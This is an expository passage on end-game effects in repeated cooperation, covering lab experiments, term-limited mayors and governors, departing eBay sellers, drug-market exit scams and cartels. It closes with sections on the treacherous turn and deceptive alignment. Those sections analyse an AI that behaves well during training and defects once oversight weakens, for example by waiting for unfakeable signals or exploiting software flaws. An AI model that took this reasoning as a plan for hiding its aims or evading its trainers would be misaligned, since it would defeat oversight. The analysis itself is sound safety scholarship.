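This experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on average cooperation. With a known end, one pair cooperated in all 44 of their choices and another cooperated once, and the other groups varied almost as widely. Each pair also played only one supergame, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found that δ has little effect on people without practice. Normann and Wallace accept in the later version of their study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2011), that people may need to play several supergames before backward induction affects their choices. They also report that people cooperated more in games with a longer expected length.

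Experiments with trust games fit this explanation. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* summarises Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim's finding that people trusted each other about equally in early rounds under fixed and random endings, but less in later rounds if the end was fixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that by the last ten of 50 supergames, people trusted more under the random ending. They also cite one study of contributions to a common fund in which a random end did not raise contributions overall but reduced the drop between the first and last rounds. A random end affects the end-game more reliably than it affects the level of cooperation before it.

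### Choosing not to know

Bruttel and colleagues let people choose whether to know the length of the game. They ran the 7-to-17-round game with 384 students in Jena, who each played two supergames. In theory the choice doesn't matter, because everyone knew the game would end by round 17. About 22% of the students preferred not to know.

| Who knew the length | Cooperation in the second-to-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
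|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

Cooperation did not drop sharply at the end when neither player knew which round was the last. When only one player knew, that player used the information to defect in the last round while the other was still cooperating.

Pairs who didn't know the game's length did not cooperate more overall than informed pairs. They started well but cooperated less than informed pairs after round 4, although this later difference was not statistically significant. Informed players can relax until the end is close, but Bruttel and colleagues suggest that players who thought the current round might be the last became anxious about being exploited and defected first.

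The evidence is thin because both players chose not to know in only about one pair in twenty. Students who turned down the information may also have already been more trusting, which would explain their high cooperation in round 1. Still, the result suggests that hiding the end can spread the loss of cooperation over more rounds without reducing the total loss.

### When experienced players cooperate

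Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data cover 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, which makes it possible to see which conditions matter. One is the condition for equilibrium, δ ≥ g/(1 + g). A stricter one asks whether a player would want to use grim trigger if she thought her partner equally likely to use it or to always defect. That requires

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ),

and game theorists then call cooperation *risk dominant*. It means that riskiness is no more than one half. With g and ℓ both 1, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 but risk dominant only from δ ≈ 0.67. Unlike the condition for equilibrium, it depends on ℓ, because a player who isn't sure of her partner has to consider what she would lose by being wrong.

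The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round.

| | First supergame | Seventh supergame | Fifteenth supergame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

(The groups for the fifteenth supergame are smaller, because many experiments stopped before that.)

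In games where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium is therefore not enough to predict that people will cooperate. Economists who study collusion often assume that firms will reach the best equilibrium available to them, and these data contradict that assumption.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two of the games had a δ of 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. In the first round of the seventh supergame, 86% of people cooperated when g and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when g was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5. Riskiness was about 0.05 in the first game and 0.35 in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only where cooperation is worthwhile even if they are very unsure that their partner will cooperate. Dal Bó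 and Fréchette helped run many of the pooled experiments, but report that the main results hold without those data.

Results from larger groups are further evidence that the equilibrium condition doesn't capture everything that affects cooperation. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while holding constant the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium, and found that cooperation fell as groups grew.

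### Playing against a known grim trigger

If people fail to cooperate because they doubt their partner, they should play close to the theory once that doubt is removed. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested this by having people play against a computer that used grim trigger and telling them exactly how it would behave. With g = 1, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. The 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames, at six values of δ.

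The students' first-round cooperation rose from 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates that cooperation among inexperienced people playing each other would rise only from about 46% to 56% over the same range. So people respond more to the future when they are certain how their partner will play. But about a quarter of the students still defected at once when δ was 0.7, although they had no reason to distrust the computer. When δ was 0.4, more than half of the students cooperated although defecting would have earned them more, and probably not out of concern for a computer's payoff. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time.

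Most unexpectedly, many people cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for the rest of the supergame, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing". If δ never changes, this cannot be the best plan, since the reasons for cooperating in round 1 apply equally in round 4. Some probably thought the end was due, like a gambler who expects red after a run of black. Others may have made mistakes, because about half of all participants also cooperated at least once after their own defection had made cooperation pointless.

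Mistakes became rarer with practice, but end-timing became more common. Among the students, it rose from 10% of supergames in the first half to 14% in the second, even though nearly half of all supergames ended after one round, leaving no opportunity for it. In games between two people, an observer could easily take this behaviour for a loss of trust in the partner. Here, some people tried to guess the unpredictable last round even though their partner was entirely predictable.

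## Last terms, last sales and other final periods outside the laboratory

Term limits make some political careers end on a date that everyone knows in advance, which is rare in other careers. A mayor who cannot stand again knows from the first day of her final term that voters cannot reward or punish her again. If she has behaved well only to keep her job, she should now behave worse, much as players in laboratory games defect in the last round.

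### Brazilian mayors

Since 1997, Brazilian mayors have been allowed to serve up to two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to trace the federal money the municipality had received since 2001. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 municipalities to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who could not. They added up the money lost to rigged purchasing, diversion of funds and inflated bills. In Itapetinga, for example, officials announced a school lunch contract one hour before bids were due, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

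| | 270 first-term mayors | 206 second-term mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money lost to corruption | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Corrupt irregularities per municipality | 1.76 | 2.15 |

Ferraz and Finan estimate the difference in stolen money at 27%. When they adjust for mayor and town characteristics, state, and audit round, the gap widens from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, or about US$55,000 per municipality.

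The extra corruption in second terms involves a lot of money, but it is a much milder change than the collapse of cooperation in the last round of a laboratory game. First-term mayors stole too, and auditors found no corruption in more than 92% of the money that second-term mayors handled. A second term is also not quite a last round, because courts can still punish a mayor and she can return to office after sitting out a term. About 12% of these second-term mayors won the office back in 2008. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of a truly final term.

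### Experience, selection and bribed auditors

Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, and winning re-election may take the same talents as corruption. The towns that re-elect mayors may be more tolerant of corruption. Ferraz and Finan addressed these possibilities by changing the comparison.

| Second-term mayors compared with | Rival explanation | Gap in percentage points |
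|---|---|---|
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or councillor before | Experience and recent contacts | 2.7 |
| First-term mayors who won again in 2004 | Political skill | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors whom a model predicted to win in 2004 | Political skill | 3.4 |
| First-term mayors who had beaten an incumbent, allowing for the margin of victory | Differences between towns | 2.8 to 4.7 |

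The prediction was necessary because corrupt mayors lost votes in 2004 as a result of the published audits, so the first-term mayors who won that year were unusually clean, regardless of their skill. The gap remains in every comparison, although several of the estimates in the table are imprecise and the one that includes former councillors falls just short of statistical significance.

Better evidence against the learning explanation comes from offences that voters would hardly notice. Auditors also recorded mismanagement, such as paying teachers out of a health grant or having too few bidders for goods that were in fact delivered. First-term and second-term mayors committed these offences about equally often. If second-term mayors had simply become better at breaking rules, they should have committed more of these offences too. The prospect of re-election seems to have restrained mayors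 only where voters could see what they were doing.

First-term mayors also worked harder as the vote approached. In their first year, they were 5.8 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to win a federal grant for public works, probably because they were new. By the election year, the difference had moved 14 points in their favour.

A mayor who wants to be re-elected has more reason to bribe the auditors, which would produce the same gap in the reports. But the gap was no larger for audits in the election year, or for mayors in the president's or state governor's party. The audits also came as a surprise and covered money already spent.

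In towns with no local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were almost 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors. The gap was only 1.4 points in towns that had one, even though journalists might be expected to strengthen the fear of losing an election. Ferraz and Finan suggest that where the press is likely to expose a corrupt mayor before the vote anyway, she gains little by restraining herself and takes what she can. Voters then remove her, so the mayors who reach a second term are more honest. The figures fit this explanation, since first-term corruption was higher in towns with local media and second-term corruption was lower. But Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that the opposite prediction follows if the press reveals what a mayor has done and not what kind of person she is, so the theory could have accommodated either result.

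### An effect that disappeared and came back

The audits continued until 2015, and *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) covers all of them. The study used the language model GPT-4 to read 2,197 reports, about 185,000 pages. Over the whole period, auditors found corruption 77% of the time on average, but were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any under a first-term mayor. The share of money lost averaged 2.7% and was only 0.15 points lower under first-term mayors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

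The model's coding is not the main reason for the weaker result. Its estimates of the share of money lost correlated at 0.47 with those of Ferraz and Finan. Three sets of human readers' estimates correlated at 0.48 to 0.71 with one another, so people also disagree about what counts as corruption. For the audits of 2003 and 2004, the model's data and two human codings all point to less corruption under first-term mayors. The effect was close to zero in the two terms from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013.

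Dahis and colleagues considered several explanations. Second-term mayors had not become more likely to seek higher office, which would have given them a new reason to behave. There was some evidence that the fast-growing Workers' Party had brought in less honest newcomers. The most interesting possible explanation is the risk of prosecution. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to be prosecuted within five years than those elected in 2000, but the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. Prosecutors can pursue mayors in either term, so when prosecution is likely, misconduct in the last term has consequences too, and the prospect of re-election adds little incentive to behave.

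This explanation fits the theory well, but it relies on matching rises and falls across four groups of mayors, and many other things changed in Brazil over those years.

### American governors

Economists had studied last terms in the United States much earlier. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared state governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again, an effect that appeared when the governor was a Democrat. In a 2003 paper, Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s and found that the effect had faded, and they suspected that their analysis had left out a relevant factor.

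*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) proposes an explanation based on changes in term limits. In the 1950s, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. States then gradually moved to two-term limits, until only Virginia kept the old rule. After the change, a governor in her last term had usually been re-elected by voters who had seen her first term, whereas before she had usually been new to the office.

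Alt and colleagues separated the two effects using 14 states that made this change. The table compares governors in their first and only term with other governors.

| | First term, can run again | Second and last term |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 4.8% lower | about 4.1% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 3.9% lower | about 3.0% lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

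The first column measures the incentive, because both governors in the comparison are in their first term and only one can run again. The second column measures competence, because neither governor can run again but one has survived an election and gained four years of experience. (The growth figure in that column is not statistically significant.)

In a state where every governor may serve two terms, an observer can only compare the columns with each other. Spending differs between them by less than 1%, because second-term governors have lost the incentive to please voters but are better at the job, and the two effects nearly cancel. The observer would therefore conclude that last terms make no difference.

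The same thing could be happening in Brazil, where every mayor may serve two terms. If voters vote out dishonest mayors, the simple comparison understates the incentive and could show no gap even when the incentive exists. Dahis and colleagues checked for this by restricting the comparison to mayors who won re-election. Their results hardly changed, so selection probably doesn't explain the missing years.

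It is less clear that a governor who spends more in her last term is doing anything wrong. Alt and colleagues treat low taxes and spending as good performance because voters tend to punish governors for raising them. But in the working-paper version of their study, Besley and Case found that the last term also affected minimum wages and workers' compensation rules. A Democrat who changes these may be doing what she believed in all along. List and Sturm (2006) found that term limits affect environmental policy too. The studies of Congress that Alt and colleagues review find that retiring members vote less often, and some find that they vote more in line with their own views.

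Politicians in their last term seem to stop holding back. They may shirk or steal, but they may also act on their convictions. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their preferences even in the first term, and voters can more easily remove those who disagree with them. Their model implies that a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off, even though it weakens the incentive that re-election provides.

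### Sellers who leave eBay

Sellers on the auction site eBay have no fixed last day, but they often know before their customers do that they are about to leave. Buyers rate each sale publicly. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

This is what one would expect if departing sellers stop packing carefully or stop sending the goods at all. Sellers have reason to protect a good record while they expect more sales. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth falls from 5% to −8%. Later negative ratings arrive 25% faster and do much less damage, which suggests that sellers take less care once their record is no longer perfect.

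But bad ratings may also cause the exit. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations are more likely to leave, and this alone would produce a cluster of complaints at the end. Suppose a seller always disappoints one buyer in fifty and quits as soon as two of her last ten buyers have complained. Her final ten sales will show a complaint rate of 20%, against a long-run rate of 2%, even though she treated buyers the same throughout. The rise in complaints before exit is therefore an upper limit on the end-game effect.

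In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) point out that a seller who leaves with a bad record may come back under a new name. They also describe sellers who build up good ratings by buying things before they start to sell. If new names are easy to get and good ratings are quick to build, a seller can have a profitable last round under any name, whenever they choose.

### Drug markets that vanished with the money

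The operators of online drug markets face a similar choice with far more money at stake. Buyers usually pay in bitcoin, and the site holds the payment until the drugs arrive. This protects buyers from dishonest dealers, but it leaves everybody's money with anonymous operators whom no customer can sue.

In March 2015 Evolution, one of the largest such markets, stopped paying out and disappeared within days. Press reports put the loss at about $12 million. The computer scientists Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin, who tracked 16 of these markets between 2013 and 2015, found that the trade as a whole was resilient to police raids and large frauds because dealers and customers moved to other sites.

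Suppose a market charges a 3% commission and holds two weeks' worth of sales at any time. If the operators run off with that money, they take as much as they would earn in commission over about 67 weeks (2 ÷ 0.03). If they care only about money and face the same risk each week that the police will shut them down, they should stay honest only if that risk is below about 1.5% a week.

When a site like Evolution closes and the money disappears, outsiders cannot tell why. The operators may have run an honest business until they judged that it would soon end. They may have planned the theft from the beginning, or fled an investigation and taken the money because they had access to it. The loss is much easier to measure than the mayors' extra corruption, but a single spectacular case does not show how often operators close down and repay everyone.

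Some markets dealt with the problem by requiring two of three digital keys to release a payment. The buyer, the dealer and the site each held one, so the operators could not move the money by themselves.

### Bonds and pensions

Most employers cannot remove the temptation to cheat, but they can hold back money until after the last day of work and withhold it from anyone caught cheating. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed this in 1974 as a way to keep police officers and inspectors honest. A recruit hands over a bond when she joins, receives interest on it during her career, and gets it back when she retires, provided nobody has caught her cheating. A pension that she would forfeit for misconduct works the same way.

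Suppose an official in her last year can steal a sum B. There is a probability p that someone finds out, in which case she must give back the money and loses a pension worth V. If she steals, she can expect (1 − p)(B + V), and if she doesn't, she gets V. Honesty pays at least as well if

V ≥ B(1 − p)/p.

Here B is $55,000, roughly the extra amount that went missing under a second-term mayor in Brazil. The last column spreads the pension over 20 years at 3% interest.

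| Chance of discovery | Smallest pension that deters the theft | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $55,000 | $3,700 |
| 25% | $165,000 | $11,100 |
| 10% | $495,000 | $33,300 |

An ordinary pension is enough if auditors catch one thief in four, but it must be very generous if they catch only one in ten. If the official has already spent the money and cannot return it, the condition becomes V ≥ B/p, and the pension in the middle row has to be $220,000. The calculation assumes that she cares only about the average outcome, so a smaller pension would deter someone who dislikes risk. It also includes only the part of the pension that she would lose.

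Few recruits could post a bond of half a million dollars, and an employer holding the money would be tempted to accuse honest employees of theft to keep it. Wanting a reputation for fairness to staff may restrain an employer that still needs recruits, but not one that is about to close.

In 1979 Edward Lazear described a way for workers to build up the bond out of their own wages. The firm pays them less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. For example, a worker might produce 100 a year for 40 years and earn 80 a year in the first half of her career and 120 in the second. Ignoring interest, the firm owes her 400 after 20 years, which she loses if it dismisses her for cheating. Lazear used this to explain why firms had compulsory retirement. A worker who earns 120 and produces 100 would like to stay forever, so the firm needs a fixed end date.

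That creates a known last round, in which the wages alone are a weak deterrent to theft. The debt shrinks by 20 a year, so the worker has only 20 left to lose at the start of her final year and almost nothing on her last day. To deter theft at the end, the firm must hold back part of her pay until after she leaves.

### Organisations and names that outlive their owners

People can also cooperate for most of a career of known length if they don't all leave at once. Jacques Crémer showed this in 1986 with a model of an organisation that continues as members join and leave.

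Imagine a firm with ten partners. Each stays for ten years, and every year the oldest retires and a new one joins. A partner who works hard gives up 3 and adds 1 to the income of every partner, including herself. This leaves her 2 worse off, so she won't work hard in her last year. But suppose the other nine work hard every year until a partner slacks before her last year, after which nobody works hard again.

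| Partner in her ninth year | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Slacks | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In a firm of ten partners where one retires each year, a partner in her ninth year works hard because the younger partners will then support her in her tenth and last. Partners with more years ahead have even more to lose. If all ten were due to retire on the same day, nobody would work hard in the last year, and by backward induction nobody would work hard in any year. Staggered retirement avoids this because no year is the last for everybody. It works only if new partners can find out how the older ones behaved and the firm itself has no known closing date.

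Political parties might restrain last-term politicians in a similar way, since the party will face the voters again even if the politician won't. The evidence suggests that parties often have little control over these politicians, even though the party tends to do worse in later elections. Klasnja and Titiunik (2017) studied Brazilian mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012 and found that a party that wins the mayor's office loses heavily at later elections. They attribute this to the combination of term limits and weak ties between politicians and their parties. Besley and Case report that the Democratic party in American states also appeared to do worse in elections after a Democratic governor's last term.

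The owner of a business has a more direct interest in what happens after she leaves if she can sell its name. A restaurant owner who serves bad food in her last year will get less for the restaurant, so she has a reason to keep up the quality until she sells. Steven Tadelis analysed such sales in 1999, in a model where customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands. In a 2002 paper he added the owners' choice of effort, and in that model owners close to retirement have just as strong an incentive to work hard as young ones.

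Owners can sell a good business name only because it is also valuable to the next owner, who may not deserve it. Tadelis found that better owners cannot reliably outbid worse ones for a good name. A market in names can therefore keep owners honest until they sell, while making a name a less reliable guide to the current owner.

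## When the last round is an opportunity and not a date

A cashier who has handled the daily takings honestly for years may steal the money and disappear on the one day when the safe holds several years' wages. She could have kept her job, but a single theft had become worth more to her than all the honest days ahead. An opportunist like her can choose her last round, unlike the mayors and retiring partners discussed so far, who knew its date in advance.

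### What keeps an instrumental agent honest

Suppose an agent cooperates for purely instrumental reasons. In each round it earns 1 by behaving well and 1 + G by betraying the people who trust it. Let V be what it expects to earn in all later rounds if they go on trusting it. Let q be the chance that they catch the betrayal and shut the agent out, after which it earns nothing. (In the lending game q stood for reputation. Here it is only the chance of getting caught.)

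If the agent behaves well, it expects 1 + V. If it betrays, it expects 1 + G + (1 − q)V, because it keeps its future only if nobody catches it. Good behaviour is therefore at least as profitable when

G ≤ qV.

Several earlier results are special cases. With a grim-trigger partner who always notices betrayal, q = 1, G is at most g and V is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds if δ ≥ g/(1 + g). In a known last round V is 0, so any gain makes betrayal profitable. A pension that an employee would forfeit for stealing deters theft by adding to V. If the same opportunity comes up in every round and a single betrayal isn't profitable, repeating it won't be.

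With δ = 0.9, V is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. Suppose the agent is certain to get caught if it betrays, and that G has never been above 5. Then it has never betrayed, however many rounds it has played. The first time G is 10, it betrays, even though its aims and reasoning haven't changed since the first round.

The table shows this case along with other ways for the condition to fail.

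| Change | G | q | V | qV | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Behaves well |
| The future shrinks (δ falls to 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Betrays |
| A bigger opportunity comes along | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Betrays |
| Detection becomes less likely | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | Betrays |
| A little of each (δ falls to 0.88) | 7 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 | Betrays |

Only the second row looks like the end-game effect, and partners can prepare for it if they know the relationship is winding down. They may get no warning of the changes in the other rows. An employer who stops checking the accounts, perhaps because they have always been in order, lowers q. In the last row, no single change would have been enough to make the agent betray.

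How much observers can learn from a clean record therefore depends on the size of the temptations the agent refused. If every instrumental agent has a qV of 9, observers learn nothing from a thousand refusals of a G of 5, just as they learn nothing from early repayments in the lending game. If observers don't know qV, they learn more from a single refusal of a G of 8 than from the thousand refusals of 5, because it rules out every instrumental agent whose qV is below 8.

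### Waiting for something better

In the example V contains only the rewards of honest work. An agent may also expect a much larger opportunity to turn up one day, and that expectation raises V. Suppose that in each future round there is a 1% chance of an opportunity worth 100, which the agent would take. V then satisfies

V = 0.9 × [0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × (1 + V)],

so V is about 16.5 instead of 9. This agent turns down a G of 15, which an agent with no such hopes would have taken. So the prospect of a large betrayal makes it more reliable in the meantime. Only about 8% of these agents would ever get their opportunity before the game ended. The other 92% would finish with perfect records, and nobody would learn what they had been waiting for.

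Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models this kind of patience. One person depends on another for information without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. Promises can't show which he is, so the adviser has to become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The stakes vary randomly each time. An enemy therefore has reason to act like a friend for a while, and Sobel works out when he benefits from exploiting the trust he has built.

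A simplified version shows how the enemy chooses when to lie. There are ten rounds, and the stake in each is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The enemy gains the stake by lying and nothing by telling the truth. The listener believes him until the first lie and never again. In the last round the enemy lies whatever the stake is, and gains 5.5 on average. With two rounds left, he lies only if the current stake is above 5.5. Because he can wait for a higher stake, the listener's trust is worth 6.75 to him before he sees the current one, so with three rounds left he lies only if the stake is at least 7.

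| Rounds left | Smallest stake at which the enemy lies |
|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 |

The enemy becomes willing to lie for smaller stakes as the end approaches, which is the ordinary end-game effect. But he may lie in the first round if the stake is 9 or 10. There is about a one-in-three chance that he will still have a perfect record after five rounds, all of it on questions worth 8 or less. A listener who checked the record without looking at the stakes would trust him even on high-stakes questions, where he is most likely to lie.

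The listener in this version is naive. In Sobel's model the listener also reasons about the adviser's motives, and a suspicious listener would act less boldly on advice about the largest questions. That caution protects the listener but wastes some good advice from friends.

### Cartels that cut prices in a boom

Firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement can't sue a member who undercuts the others, so only the prospect of losing future profits holds them together. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found that the temptation to undercut is often greater when demand is high than in recessions, when firms are desperate for customers.

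Suppose four firms share a market, δ is 0.8, and each period is equally likely to be a boom or a slump, regardless of the previous period. At the full monopoly price, each firm earns 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom. A firm that undercuts slightly takes almost all the customers, so it earns about four times as much that period. After that, the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. At this δ, the firms expect four more periods, so V is four times the average profit.

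| Cartel's price in booms | Profit per firm in a boom | Gain from undercutting in a boom, G | Future profit at risk, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monopoly price | 30 | 90 | 80 |
| Lower price | 20 | 60 | 60 |

At the full price, each firm would undercut the others in the first boom. If the cartel lowers the price until each firm earns only 20 in a boom, the gain from cheating falls faster than the value of future cooperation, and the agreement just holds. In slumps, a firm gains only 30 by cheating at the full price, so the cartel can safely charge it.

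The argument depends on booms being temporary. A boom raises G immediately but doesn't change V, because a slump in the next period is as likely as ever. If a boom were likely to last for years, V would rise too, and the extra temptation might disappear.

Rotemberg and Saloner thought their theory fitted the record of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s, and cement prices over the business cycle. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* later gave the theory less support. It examined prices and profit margins across manufacturing industries and found little sign of price wars in concentrated industries, in booms or in recessions. However, prices in high-margin industries did tend to move against the business cycle more than elsewhere, as the model predicts. The theory can be right about the temptation to defect even if few real cartels adjust their prices so carefully.

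### Raising the stakes on purpose

The cartel lowers G to keep its members from cheating. Partners who don't yet know each other can keep G low from the start by trusting each other with very little. They can then raise the stakes gradually, hoping that opportunists will reveal themselves while the losses are small.

This works only if the opportunist can't do better by waiting, so the pace matters. Suppose each partner earns the current stake from mutual cooperation, and the opportunist can earn four times the stake by betraying (g = 3). His δ is 0.6 because he is impatient or doubts that the partnership will last. The table gives his payoffs as multiples of the current stake.

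| Stakes in the next round | Betray now | Cooperate now, betray next round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 4 | 3.88 |
| 25% higher | 4 | 4 |
| Twice as high | 4 | 5.8 |
| Ten times as high | 4 | 25 |

If the stakes rise by 20% a round, he betrays in the first round, when there is least to lose, but if they double each round, he waits. A trial period with trivial tasks, followed by full responsibility, corresponds to the last row and would catch almost nobody of this kind. Partners who begin at a tenth of the full stake and raise it by 20% a round need 13 increases to reach the full amount, and even two honest partners must accept that delay.

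Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) analyses partnerships in which both sides are unsure of each other and set the stakes jointly. It shows that only one equilibrium survives a strong condition ruling out those the partners would want to renegotiate, and that in this equilibrium they start small. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), examines the best arrangements available to the partners without that condition. The stakes still generally start small and grow, but opportunists reveal themselves quickly, unlike in the equilibrium that the condition selects. Renegotiation plausibly causes trouble because two partners who have just passed the first test both want to skip the remaining delay. An opportunist who foresees this has a reason to pass the test too, as in the bottom rows of the table.

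Watson also found that good partners can cooperate, however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if they start with small enough stakes. This works because halving the first stake halves the loss from an immediate betrayal but delays the full partnership by only a few rounds.

However, a steady increase in stakes will not expose a patient opportunist, because it raises the value of his future along with the value of betrayal. If his δ is 0.9 instead of 0.6, he gets 4 by betraying now and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 by waiting a round, so he waits even if the stakes never rise. He cooperates reliably until something changes G without changing V, or until his future shortens. Gradual stakes filter out people who would have betrayed soon anyway, and the opportunists who remain are the ones with the most to gain from a good record.

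### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers would have good reason to cooperate, because they could shut it down or alter it. It would lose that reason once it was too strong for them to stop. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". He concluded that developers can't establish that a system is safe by watching it behave well while it is under their control, since a hostile system would also behave well then.

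In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked how ordinary training might produce such a system. Training adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well on some objective. Because training selects only on behaviour, it can fail to distinguish a system that has adopted the training objective from one that pursues its own aims and scores well because it understands what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind *deceptively aligned*.

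The paper illustrates the incentive with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, two during training and three afterward. If it goes to B during training, training will change it so that it goes to A on every later trip.

| Robot's plan | Training trips | Later trips | Visits to B |
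|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

In training, G is one visit, q is 1 and V is three visits, so the robot behaves well. When training ends, q drops to 0 and the robot heads for B. V is also falling, but the robot would head for B on the first trip after training no matter how many trips were left.

Now suppose the robot can't tell which trip it is on. It can only go to B with some fixed probability p each time, which gives it an expected

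5p − 7p² + 3p³

visits. This is highest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56. (The paper gives 0.61, but the example as described yields 5/9.) Hiding the end of training therefore doesn't remove the incentive to betray. It does make betrayal much less rewarding, since the robot now expects 1.13 visits instead of 3, and it gives itself away during training about 80% of the time.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could keep an advanced system in such ignorance. The system might notice that it has been running longer than before, or that it is in the real world instead of a simulation. It might wait for something its trainers could hardly fake, such as the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. It could also look for exceptionally good opportunities that are too rare to come up in training, much as Sobel's enemy holds out for a 9.

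They list three conditions for deceptive alignment, each of which corresponds to part of the reasoning behind G ≤ qV.

| Condition | Its part in the reasoning | What the system does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims extend beyond the next change to its parameters | Gives it a V to protect | Pursues its own aims at once |
| It understands that training selects for a certain objective, and roughly which | Lets it foresee q | Sees no reason to hold back |
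| It expects the threat of modification to end | Promises a time when q will be low | Always betrays or never does |

The third condition concerns what the system expects, which may be wrong. A system that overestimated its chances would defect too early and get caught. There can also be a last round without a scheduled end to training, because a system that can itself remove the threat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software it runs on, can bring one about.

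The paper also discusses a scenario from the researcher Paul Christiano in which many such systems help run the world's infrastructure. People could probably recover from a betrayal by one of them. But a failure during a war or a natural disaster might overwhelm the people who would normally respond, which would lower q for all the other systems at once and could lead many of them to betray too.

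### How far the comparison with opportunists goes

Like the reputation models, the argument mainly assumes that the agent has stable aims, looks far enough ahead to give up a gain now for a larger one later, and judges its chances reasonably well. It also assumes that only consequences restrain the agent. Under these assumptions, the conclusion follows as surely as it does for the borrower who defaults on her last loan.

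But a partner in those models can only refuse further dealings, while trainers can also change what the agent wants. For an agent with lasting aims, that is worse than exclusion because the retrained agent will work against those aims. The threat therefore gives the agent even more reason to behave well under training.

Another difference, which is harder to deal with, is that experimenters such as Reuben and Suetens have observed many human opportunists and can estimate how common they are. The treacherous-turn argument describes what a certain kind of system would do but includes no estimate of how often training produces one, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

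One objection is that training may instil the good conduct itself. If a system is rewarded for honest work in millions of varied cases, it may come to value honest work, and then no opportunity will tempt it. Hubinger and colleagues call this internalisation and offer a reason to expect it. A deceptive system has to put effort into working out what its trainers want and watching for chances to betray them. A system that already wants the right thing can put all its effort into the task, so training that favours speed should favour that system. They add that watching might take little effort compared with a difficult task.

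Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. The system may learn what training rewards faster than training can reshape its aims. Once it acts perfectly for instrumental reasons, its score no longer depends on its aims, so training has little left to correct and the aims it has then tend to stay. Many different aims would also produce good behaviour in training, and only a few of them are the intended ones. Nobody has measured the relative strength of the arguments on each side, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative.

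Internalisation might also be partial. Suppose training gives the system a dislike of betrayal worth c to it, so that it behaves well as long as G ≤ qV + c. This resembles the efficiency-seeking people in Chakraborty's experiment, who would cooperate to the end only if the stakes were small enough. Such a system would be safer than a pure opportunist in every situation, but it would still defect when G exceeded qV + c, and tests with small temptations wouldn't reveal this.

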